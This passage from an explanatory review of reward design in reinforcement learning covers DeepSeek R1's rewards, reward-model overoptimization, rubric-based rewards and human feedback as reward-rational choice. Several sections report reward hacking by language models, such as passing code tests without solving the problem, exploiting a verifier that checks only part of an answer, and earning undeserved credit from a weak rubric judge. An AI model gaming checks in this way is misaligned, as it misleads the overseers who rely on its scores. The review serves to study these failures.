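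$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Suppose that, ignoring the format reward, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and that four of the 16 answers are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the correct answers more probable and the wrong ones less so. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

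This reward is sparse, but the language model had already learned a good deal of mathematics from its training text. At the start of reinforcement learning, it solved 15.6% of the problems in AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students. If it had the same chance of solving every problem, at least one of 16 answers would be correct 93% of the time, but real problems vary in difficulty.

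R1-Zero's success rate on AIME rose to 77.9% during training, well above the average human competitor's. Its answers also grew much longer and it increasingly rechecked its work, although the reward specified only the goal and not how to reach it. DeepSeek's researchers had left out demonstrations because they suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model could discover.

The reward also left out other qualities that make an answer useful. R1-Zero was hard to read, switched between English and Chinese in the middle of its reasoning, and was weak at writing and general questions. To reduce the language switching, the researchers added another hand-specified reward, the share of words in the intended language. This made the language more consistent but slightly lowered performance.

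### The return to learned rewards

For the finished model, R1, DeepSeek brought back demonstrations and, in the final stage of reinforcement learning, learned rewards. It kept the accuracy reward for maths, code and logic. For other requests, one reward model scored helpfulness and another scored safety. DeepSeek trained the safety model on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe, and the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of answers. In place of a human judge, DeepSeek-V3, an earlier language model, compared each pair four times, with the order of the answers shuffled. The researchers kept only pairs with a clear winner and made sure that the winning answers were not longer overall than the losing ones.

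The table shows R1-Zero, the model just before this final stage, and the finished R1:

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | Before the final stage | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, problems solved | 77.9% | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| Codeforces programming contests, share of human competitors beaten | 80.4% | 92.1% | 96.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, win rate on general requests | 24.7% | 62.1% | 87.6% |
| ArenaHard, score on difficult user requests | 53.6 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

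R1-Zero was already about as good as the finished model at competition maths but far behind on general requests, where the final stage made the most difference. Part of that gain may come from how DeepSeek measured it. A version of GPT-4 judged the answers on the last two benchmarks, and DeepSeek-V3 had labelled the training pairs using ArenaHard's own judging format. A model trained to score well with one AI judge would probably also score well with another that follows similar instructions.

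DeepSeek used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training on them risked reward hacking. In one example from the paper, the helpfulness reward kept rising while the model's Codeforces score fell.

The choice between human rankings and checkable rewards depends less on how hard a problem is for people than on whether a program can recognise a good answer. DeepSeek's researchers expect reinforcement learning to surpass people on any task with a reliable check, but they say large-scale training is still an open challenge for tasks such as writing. A researcher quoted in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* similarly considers maths and code better suited to reinforcement learning than people's subjective reading preferences.

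### When a learned reward stops helping

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a language model can be trained to maximise a learned reward before its answers get worse. Doing this with people would take an enormous number of comparisons, so they used a reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of human judges and treated its score as the true reward. They labelled 100,000 comparisons with this model, trained smaller reward models on most of these labels, then trained language models to maximise the smaller models' predictions.

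The predicted reward kept rising, while the true reward rose at first and then fell. With reinforcement learning, the true reward followed the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $d$ measures how far the model has drifted from its starting point. It is the square root of the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{start}})$, the quantity in InstructGPT's penalty. (The $\beta$ here is a property of the reward model and has nothing to do with the weight of that penalty.) With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, for example, the true reward peaks at 1.36 when $d$ is 2.7, is back to zero when $d$ is 7.4, and goes on falling.

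Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example of how this can happen. If longer answers are usually better in the training data, the reward model learns to score them more highly. The language model then keeps lengthening its answers well past the point where length helps. Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing.

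In these experiments, the penalty for drifting from the starting model helped no more than stopping training early would have. At a given distance from that model, the true reward was the same with or without the penalty. Gao and colleagues warn that other training settings might give a different result.

Fresh comparisons look more promising, at least on paper. Suppose that the training covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each round, and that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same. The total true reward is then

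$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\Big(\alpha - \beta \log \frac{d}{k}\Big) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d) + \beta\, d \log k.$$

In the example above, four rounds would raise the true reward at $d = 7.4$ from zero to about 5.1. Gao and colleagues derived this formula but did not test it, and they expect it to fail if the rounds become too short.

The study also leaves out the problem that people's comparisons may not reflect what they want, because it defined the true reward as whatever the judging model preferred.

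*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same problem in methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. The same curve fits their results, with GPT-4's verdicts used in place of the true reward. Less is known about how many comparisons it takes to postpone the decline. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of data but did not find a clear law for its effect.

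### When a programmed check can be gamed

A programmed check stays the same however far the model drifts, but its gaps also remain. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) isolates this problem in a small task. The model receives six digits, each 1 or 2, and a rule that replaces each digit with a pair. If the rule turns 1 into 12 and 2 into 21, the input 122112 becomes 12 21 21 12 12 21. The check requires a final answer of the right length but tests only its last pair. Any string of twelve 1s and 2s that ends in 21 therefore earns the same reward as the correct answer, so the reward gives the model no reason to work out the other ten digits.

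Test cases for code have the same weakness, because a program can pass every test and still fail on untested inputs. A model can therefore earn the full reward by writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. As with the boat race, a person who notices this can fix the tests.

Reward hacking is difficult to notice. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) report in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* that researchers have seen it in many settings, usually by reading records of what an agent did. They therefore planted loopholes in a collection of text games, so that a program can record each time a language model uses one. This gives exact counts, but only for loopholes that somebody thought of in advance.

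### Rubrics: criteria in words, scored by a model

Many requests have answers that are harder to check than a maths solution but easier to check than a story. A medical answer has no single correct wording, but a doctor can list what it should contain. A *rubric* is such a list, with a weight for each criterion, and a language model judges which criteria an answer meets. The rubric resembles an instruction because it describes what is wanted before the answer exists, while the model's verdict resembles evaluative feedback because it applies to one particular answer after it is written.

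Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used between 7 and 20 criteria for each prompt. In the simplest version, the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer $y$ meets:

$$r(x, y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x, y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise. If there is only one criterion and a program can check it, the formula reduces to DeepSeek's accuracy reward. In another version, the judge sees the whole rubric and gives one overall score, which worked better in most of the tests.

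They trained a model with seven billion parameters on medical questions, and tested it on 1,000 questions from HealthBench, a benchmark with rubrics written by physicians:

| Reward during training | Score on HealthBench |
|---|---|
| Judge's score from 1 to 10, with no rubric | 23.9% |
| The same, with a reference answer for comparison | 31.7% |
| Rubric by a language model, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
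| Rubric by a language model that had a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric by physicians | 34.8% |

Language models wrote rubrics about as useful as the physicians' when they had a good answer to work from, so people can supply only that answer. Using the same general criteria for every prompt worked less well than writing a rubric for each one, because the general criteria missed what each question required.

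*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that, under a weighted sum, an answer can make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting several easy ones. For a question about chest pain, for example, "tells the person to seek emergency care" has a weight of 1, "explains possible causes" and "asks about other symptoms" have 0.7 each, and "uses plain language" has 0.3. An answer that meets everything except the first criterion scores $1.7/2.7 = 0.63$, while one that only tells the person in plain language to call an ambulance scores $1.3/2.7 = 0.48$. One remedy is to group criteria so that an answer gets credit for a group only if it meets every criterion in it.

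### How models game rubrics

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated two ways in which a rubric can fail. The judge can apply it wrongly, or the rubric itself can leave something out. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models then graded the same answers with the same rubrics. At regular intervals, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the model had just begun to earn credit, and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected:

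| Judge during training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weak judge, most of what the model had newly learned was how to get undeserved credit. The judge's most common error was to accept an answer that met only one part of a two-part criterion. The model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

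This casts some doubt on the size of the earlier gains from rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini as the judge during training and, in their main comparison, for the final test.

A stronger judge did not solve the second problem. The panel preferred the model trained with the stronger judge on 85.8% of prompts when it compared medical answers using the rubrics, but it preferred the model from before training on 78.4% when it compared answers without them. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

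Mahmoud and colleagues suspect the cause is what rubrics usually list. In theirs, about 90% of the weight was for things an answer should contain, and only 9% was for avoiding errors or other faults. It is easy to list facts that belong in an answer, but hard to list every way it might mislead. The trained model wrote much longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. The evidence is limited because all the graders were language models, each setup had a single training run, and the researchers did not test whether rubrics with more penalties would help.

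As a remedy, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes hiding some of the criteria at random on each training step, so that the rubric keeps changing. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known biases in a judge to see when a model starts to exploit each one.

### How DeepSeek combines the signals in 2026

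The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes an experiment that used checkable rewards for problems with a definite answer and rubrics for open-ended questions. This combination did better than either kind of reward alone.

DeepSeek now divides tasks in much the same way. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that simple rules and test cases still supply the reward where answers are easy to verify. For everything else, the company has replaced reward models that only output a number with a language model that reasons about each answer using a rubric before scoring it. The same network also writes the answers, and reinforcement learning trains it in both roles. DeepSeek says the approach needs only a small set of human annotations.

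DeepSeek also no longer combines the signals in a single reward. It trains more than ten specialist models, each with rewards suited to its field. The final model then learns to match the specialists' word probabilities on answers it writes itself. This replaces the stage in which R1 trained on accuracy, helpfulness and safety together. The designers must still balance the aims, now by setting a weight for each specialist.

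A model that judges its own answers may miss their faults. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), a small model trained directly on its own rubric scores wrote more repetitive stories, with its repetition score rising from 11.5 to 13.6, and inserted stray symbols into them. A version that introduced the criteria gradually and compared answers in pairs, instead of scoring them one at a time, lowered the repetition score to 7.5.

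## The forms of feedback compared with one another and with hand-specified rewards

DeepSeek gives each of its specialist models the kind of reward that suits the model's field. To make such a choice, a designer has to know what each form of feedback requires and what it can achieve. The table compares five systems from earlier sections.

| | TAMER | COACH | Christiano et al. | Kaplan et al. | Eureka |
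|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the person supplies | Approval or disapproval, by key press | Approval or disapproval, by game controller | Choices between two clips | A list of English instructions and code that labels game frames | A task description, the simulator's code and a written measure of success |
| What the system fits to this input | A model of the trainer's approval | The policy itself | A reward model | A network that matches frames to sentences | Nothing; a language model writes the reward as code |
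| Behaviour that each input covers | One action | One action, with fading credit for earlier ones | A clip of one or two seconds | The stretch up to the next instruction | The whole task |
| Hand-specified reward still in use? | No | No | No | Yes, the game's points | Only to select among the machine-written rewards |
| Human effort | About 15 minutes for Tetris | Under two minutes per behaviour | 700 comparisons for a robot task, 5,500 for an Atari game | 60 instructions, several playthroughs and the labelling code | One description and one measure of success per task |
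| Result against a hand-specified reward | Faster start in Tetris, far fewer lines in the end | Not compared on the robot | Close to it in robot tasks, mixed in Atari | 3,500 points in Montezuma's Revenge, against 0 for the same algorithm with the game's points alone | As good as the experts' rewards or better on 24 of 29 tasks |

The last row can't be used to rank the systems, because each research group chose its own tasks and standard of comparison. Christiano and colleagues ran the fairest test by training agents on the same tasks with and without the written reward. Kaplan and colleagues' agent and Eureka both relied partly on a written reward or measure of success, so their results don't show that human input can replace one.

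The figures for effort are also hard to compare. A key press, a sentence and a choice between clips take different amounts of time, and some of the work, such as choosing the features for TAMER's model, came before any feedback.

### Feedback as a choice among options

A common formula would at least show what an agent can infer from each form. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat every piece of feedback as a choice that a person makes, more or less reliably, according to the reward they have in mind. Their account has three parts:

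- a set of options $\mathcal{C}$, which the person may see in front of them (two clips) or merely have available (every possible push on a robot's arm);
- a mapping $\psi$ from each option to a run of behaviour, because a reward function can score behaviour but not a push or a sentence;
- a rationality parameter $\beta$, which sets how reliably the person picks the best option.

The probability that a person with reward $r$ picks option $c$ is then

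$$P(c \mid r) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c))\big)}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} \exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c'))\big)}.$$

If an option could lead to several runs, the formula uses their average reward. When $\beta$ is 0, the person picks at random, and as $\beta$ grows, the person becomes nearly certain to pick the best option. Jeon and colleagues derive the formula from the idea that people settle for options that are good enough. The formula gives the pattern of choice with the highest entropy among all those that fall short of the best reward by a given average amount, so it adds no further assumptions about the person.

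The program works backwards from the choice to the reward with Bayes' rule, $P(r \mid c) \propto P(c \mid r)\,P(r)$.

For a comparison, the options are the two clips, and each maps to itself. With $\beta = 1$, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model that Christiano and colleagues used. Suppose the program assigns equal probability to two candidate rewards. Under the first, the clips score 2 and 1, and under the second they score 1 and 2. If the person picks the first clip, the probability of the first candidate rises from 0.5 to 0.73 with $\beta = 1$, and to 0.993 with $\beta = 5$.

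A correction needs a less obvious mapping. When a person pushes a robot's arm in the middle of a movement, the options are all the pushes they could have made, including none. The program maps a push to a whole path by bending the planned path smoothly towards the new position, with both ends fixed. Suppose that an arm is about to pass close to a vase and that only three options exist:

| Push away from the vase | Risk to the vase | Extra effort |
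|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0 |
| 10 cm | 1 | 1 |
| 20 cm | 0 | 4 |

The person pushes the arm by 10 cm. Three candidate rewards each subtract the extra effort plus 0, 1 or 5 times the risk. With $\beta = 1$, they give this push probabilities of 0.27, 0.79 and 0.12. A person who didn't care about the vase would probably have left the arm alone, and one who cared about little else would have pushed it further. If the three candidates were equally likely at the start, the second now has a probability of 0.67. A plain comparison between the old path and the new one couldn't have counted against the third candidate.

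The extra inference is only as accurate as the assumed options. If the program assumes the person could have pushed the arm by 20 cm, but they couldn't reach that far, it will wrongly infer that they didn't want to. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge this risk whenever the person isn't explicitly shown the options.

They also apply the formula to hand-specified rewards. The options are the reward functions the designer might have written, and each one maps to the behaviour it produces in the environments where the designer tried it out. A written reward that works there is evidence about the intended reward, but it doesn't settle what the designer would want elsewhere. In a simulated example, the designer's weights made a robot arm move correctly in two training scenes. So did many other weights, but some of those produced bad movements in two new scenes. One corrected path and one comparison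 ruled out every set of weights that failed there. The example shows that a designer can use a written reward and human feedback together, with each making up for gaps in the other, but because the researchers constructed it, it doesn't show how often so little feedback would be enough.

### Feedback that fits the formula badly

Approval fits the formula only after some adjustment. Jeon and colleagues treat +1 as a choice of what the robot did and −1 as a choice of what the trainer expected it to do, which is consistent with MacGlashan and colleagues' finding that people's approval depends on earlier behaviour. This makes approval a comparison, but the program observes only what the robot did and has to infer what the trainer expected. The formula also scores whole runs, whereas a TAMER trainer judges single actions. A variant replaces the reward of a run with the Q-value of an action, which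 is close to how Knox and Stone understood approval.

Ratings fit the framework less well. Under the version in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, every score from 1 to 10 maps to the same behaviour, the clip being rated, so the formula gives all ten scores the same probability and the program learns nothing from the rating. The researchers instead trained their model to predict the scores directly.

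For an instruction, the options are the sentences the person could have used, and each sentence maps to all the runs consistent with it. The formula has an advantage over a literal reading because it accounts for what the person could have said instead. A robot that stands still obeys "Do not go into the water", but a person who wanted it to stand still would have said so. Advice about the route is harder to handle. Kaplan and colleagues wrote "climb down the ladder" because the key lay beyond it, not because they valued the bottom of the ladder for its own sake. A program that treated the sentence as evidence of a lasting preference would have to revise that inference as soon as it read "climb up the ladder".

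In its standard form, the formula also assumes that people judge a clip by its total reward. Knox and colleagues found evidence in 2022 that people judge clips by regret, which counts against the formula too.

### How reliably people choose

Suppose the person in the comparison above picks the wrong clip. With $\beta = 1$, the probability of the right candidate falls from 0.5 to 0.27, and a few more answers can correct the error. With $\beta = 5$, it falls to 0.007. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, prove that the probability of a mistaken choice under the true reward shrinks exponentially as the assumed $\beta$ rises. If the person never makes mistakes, however, the true reward remains among the best explanations whatever value the program assumes. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise researchers who have to guess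 $\beta$ to guess low.

Earlier researchers usually set $\beta$ to a single value, often 1, for every kind of feedback. Ghosal and colleagues instead estimated it by giving people a known reward and finding the value of $\beta$ that best explained their feedback. The task used a grid of coloured tiles, with each colour worth a stated amount. Seven people gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. The researchers deliberately made the demonstrations hard by running the game at six steps a second and having the agent keep sliding in its last direction whenever the player failed to press a key in time.

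For each reward function, the program estimated $\beta$ from the other four and then tried to learn the reward. Using this estimate instead of assuming $\beta = 1$ significantly improved what it learned from demonstrations ($p = 0.02$). The improvement was clearest when the program could choose which kind of feedback to ask for ($p = 0.0001$). The estimate made no significant difference for comparisons ($p = 0.34$), which people answered almost perfectly. The sample is small, and the participants knew the reward, as in Knox and colleagues' delivery game, so the study measures only how reliably people can express a goal they already know.

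In simulations where $\beta$ was the same for every kind of feedback, the most informative kind depended on the value of $\beta$. Demonstrations were best when the simulated person was reliable, and comparisons were best when the person was erratic. An erratic demonstrator may take any of a huge number of routes, most of which reveal little. With a comparison, the program can limit the choice to two routes whose differences are informative.

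### Demonstrations and comparisons without mistakes

If people make no mistakes, the better form of feedback depends on how much of it they give. Larian, Lin and colleagues proved in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (July 2026) that unlimited comparisons narrow down the reward more than unlimited demonstrations do.

Suppose a clean path, a muddy path and a thorny path all lead to a goal. A demonstration on the clean path rules out any reward under which mud or thorns would be better, but it leaves open which of the two is worse. Comparing the muddy path with the thorny one provides that missing ranking.

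The proof generalises this example. A demonstration implies that the chosen route is at least as good as each other route from the same starting point. Each of these implications is a comparison, so a complete set of comparisons rules out every reward that demonstrations rule out. It rules out more if it includes a ranking that the demonstrations don't imply, such as mud above thorns.

The result assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the feedback is unlimited and free of mistakes. It also assumes that people can compare any two runs, even from different starting points, and that at least one ranking does not already follow from the demonstrations. Given these assumptions, the conclusion follows almost directly from the definitions. It concerns how many candidate rewards remain, not how well the agent behaves. For example, ranking mud above thorns can rule out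 some rewards, but it changes the agent's behaviour only if something blocks the clean path.

With little feedback, the order is reversed. When Larian and colleagues allowed five queries of one kind in a small grid world, demonstrations left the fewest candidates, because a single demonstration counts against many alternatives. Comparisons needed 15 to 20 queries to become about as informative. In an earlier simulation, Jeon and colleagues likewise found demonstrations better at the start and comparisons better for fine adjustments. A designer with only a few minutes of someone's time should therefore ask for demonstrations if the person can give good ones, and for comparisons if they can't, as with the Hopper's backflip.

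Larian and colleagues also prove that unlimited feedback in one environment may not be enough. If there are no thorns where the agent trains, no amount of feedback on its behaviour there will show how bad thorns are. Their remedy is to collect feedback in several environments, each chosen to expose something the others don't. A hand-specified reward has an advantage here because a designer can write down a penalty for thorns without showing the agent any.

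### Six kinds of feedback from a simulated teacher

Larian and colleagues' experiments took place in grid worlds. For harder tasks, *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (February 2025) compares six kinds of feedback, all of which a program generated:

| Kind of feedback | What the reward model learned from | How the program produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | A score from 1 to 10 for a clip | Sorted the clips' returns into ten bands |
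| Comparison | The better of two clips | Compared their returns and left out near-ties |
| Demonstration | A clip of expert behaviour | Ran the best of several trained agents |
| Correction | A better clip from the same starting point | Ran the best of several trained agents |
| Description | A value for a group of similar situations and actions | Averaged the true reward over the group |
| Descriptive preference | The better of two such groups | Compared their averages |

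Six of the ten environments had simulated robots that walked, ran or swam, one had a robot arm, and three were driving tasks. Each dataset contained 10,000 clips of up to 50 steps, except that datasets of the last two kinds contained 10,000 groups. The researchers trained a reward model on each dataset, then kept it fixed while an agent learned from it.

In three environments, at least some kinds of feedback produced agents as good as the experts. On two of the robots, Swimmer and Ant, the agents did much worse than agents trained on the true reward. Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally gave the best results, although demonstrations did best on Swimmer. Comparisons, the most common choice in practice, had no general advantage.

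These results are little help in choosing which kind of feedback to ask a person for, because the program computed all the feedback from the true reward or from experts trained on that reward. Descriptions benefited most. A list of the average reward in 10,000 kinds of situation is close to a copy of the reward function and removes most of the credit assignment problem, while a comparison shows only which of two totals is larger. No person could write such a list for a task whose reward they can't specify, and the researchers expect descriptions to be hard to collect.

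They also added random errors to the feedback. On the HalfCheetah robot, descriptions were least affected, while reward models trained on ratings and comparisons moved further from the true reward. Moderate errors sometimes even improved the agents that learned from corrections, perhaps because they kept the reward model from overweighting tiny differences. Human errors are less random than these, since trainers are biased towards approval.

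On HalfCheetah, averaging the reward models for all six kinds of feedback worked as well as using the best single kind. On another robot, Walker2d, it did no better than the single kinds did on average. Combining kinds of feedback therefore does not reliably work as well as choosing the best one.

A designer also can't choose a form of feedback by checking which reward model agrees best with the true reward. On Ant, the learned rewards agreed closely with the true reward but the agents still performed poorly, while on Humanoid the agents performed almost as well as the experts despite weaker agreement.

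### Counting bits

The forms also differ in how much information one piece of feedback can carry. A choice among $n$ options carries $\log_2 n$ bits if all are equally likely, and less otherwise. A choice between two clips therefore carries at most 1 bit. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) gives this limit as a weakness of comparisons. A choice among Kaplan and colleagues' 18 commands carries up to $\log_2 18 \approx 4.2$ bits, and a score from 1 to 10 carries up to 3.3.

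Counting the bits an answer can carry can suggest ways to improve feedback. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) replaces the choice between two options with a slider that also shows how strongly the person prefers one. An answer on a slider with 21 positions can carry up to 4.4 bits. The paper's two user studies with a real robot suggest that the extra detail helps the robot learn.

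However, counting bits doesn't measure how useful feedback is. The 60 instructions for Montezuma's Revenge contain at most about 250 bits and the 5,500 comparisons for an Atari game contain up to 5,500 (ignoring ties), but the comparisons weren't necessarily 22 times as useful.

One reason is that an answer can be unpredictable without revealing anything about the reward. The information that an answer provides about the reward is

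$$I = H(\text{answer}) - H(\text{answer} \mid \text{reward}),$$

where $H$ measures uncertainty in bits. The second term is the uncertainty that would remain if the program already knew the person's reward. If the two clips are identical, the person picks at random, both terms are 1 and the program learns nothing. If half of the candidate rewards clearly favour one clip and half the other, the second term is close to 0 and the answer is worth nearly a full bit.

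Bıyık and colleagues describe a self-driving car that has narrowed its passenger's preferred merging speed to between 20 and 30 miles an hour. Asking whether 24.9 or 25.1 would be better could halve the range, but hardly anyone could tell the difference. They show that an established method, which chooses questions only by how unpredictable the answer is, rates a pair of identical clips as highly as any other question.

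Feedback can also give information about the reward that is irrelevant to the task. In one of Larian and colleagues' simulated worlds, the agent mainly had to avoid lava. An emergency stop and a comparison are both choices between two options, yet randomly chosen stops taught the agent more than randomly chosen comparisons. The stops mostly came just before the agent entered the lava, whereas the two routes in a random comparison seldom differed in whether they touched it.

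For instructions, the bit count leaves out most of the knowledge. The 4.2 bits only select a sentence from a list, and the network had to learn from labelled frames which screens match each sentence.

The count of bits also leaves out people's time. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty from the value of each question, and their program stops asking when no remaining question's value exceeds its penalty. But the designer has to decide how many bits a minute of someone's time is worth, which is much like choosing a weight in a hand-specified reward.

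### Is feedback prior knowledge?

Von Rueden and colleagues require prior knowledge to exist beforehand, be independent of the learning algorithm and have a formal representation. Approvals and comparisons do not clearly meet any of these conditions.

People give most of this feedback while the agent is learning. COACH is the hardest case because the content of an approval depends on what the agent has learned so far, so nobody could have known that content beforehand.

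Comparisons also resemble ordinary labels, with a pair of clips as the input and the person's choice as the label. Christiano and colleagues' program picks the pairs on which its reward models disagree, which is active learning, a method the survey excludes. Each comparison applies to a single pair of clips, so the network has to learn the general rule, whereas the density rule in the survey's lake example already applies to every pair of depths.

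However, people can have the knowledge before they give the signal. They knew what a good backflip looks like before the Hopper made its first jump, and their comparisons only expressed that knowledge. Similarly, an engineer knows the physics before writing the line of code that adds it to a loss function.

A reinforcement learning agent also learns from its own experience, which shows how the environment responds to actions but not which outcomes people want. The person supplies that information, so the agent learns from two separate sources, as the definition requires. Ordinary labelling has only one source of information, and the labels are part of it.

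Reward-rational choice brings human feedback closer to the formal representation. If people choose without mistakes, a preference for the first clip becomes the inequality $r(\xi_1) \ge r(\xi_2)$. Like the rule about water density, this inequality defines a violation that training can penalise. But it comes from the researchers' assumption about how people choose, which Knox and colleagues' experiment gives reason to doubt.

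The argument about two sources is the strongest of the three, though it depends on what counts as the learning system. Comparisons are outside knowledge for the agent as a whole but only training labels for the reward model inside it.

A finished reward model fits the definition better than the comparisons used to train it. Once its designers stop updating it and use it to train a new agent, it is a mathematical function that exists before that training and is explicitly built into it. However, training with a frozen reward model led to lasting reward hacking in some of Ibarz and colleagues' tests. Comparisons are valuable partly because they depend on the agent's current behaviour, but the definition rules out that dependence.

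Instructions written in advance pass the timing test, although an English sentence is hardly formal until a network or a program interprets it. Eureka's reward code passes every test, but by then it is a set of equations, which the survey puts in a separate category.

If the survey required only that knowledge exist before the update it influences, approvals and comparisons would qualify. But so would the labels in active learning, which the survey was meant to exclude.
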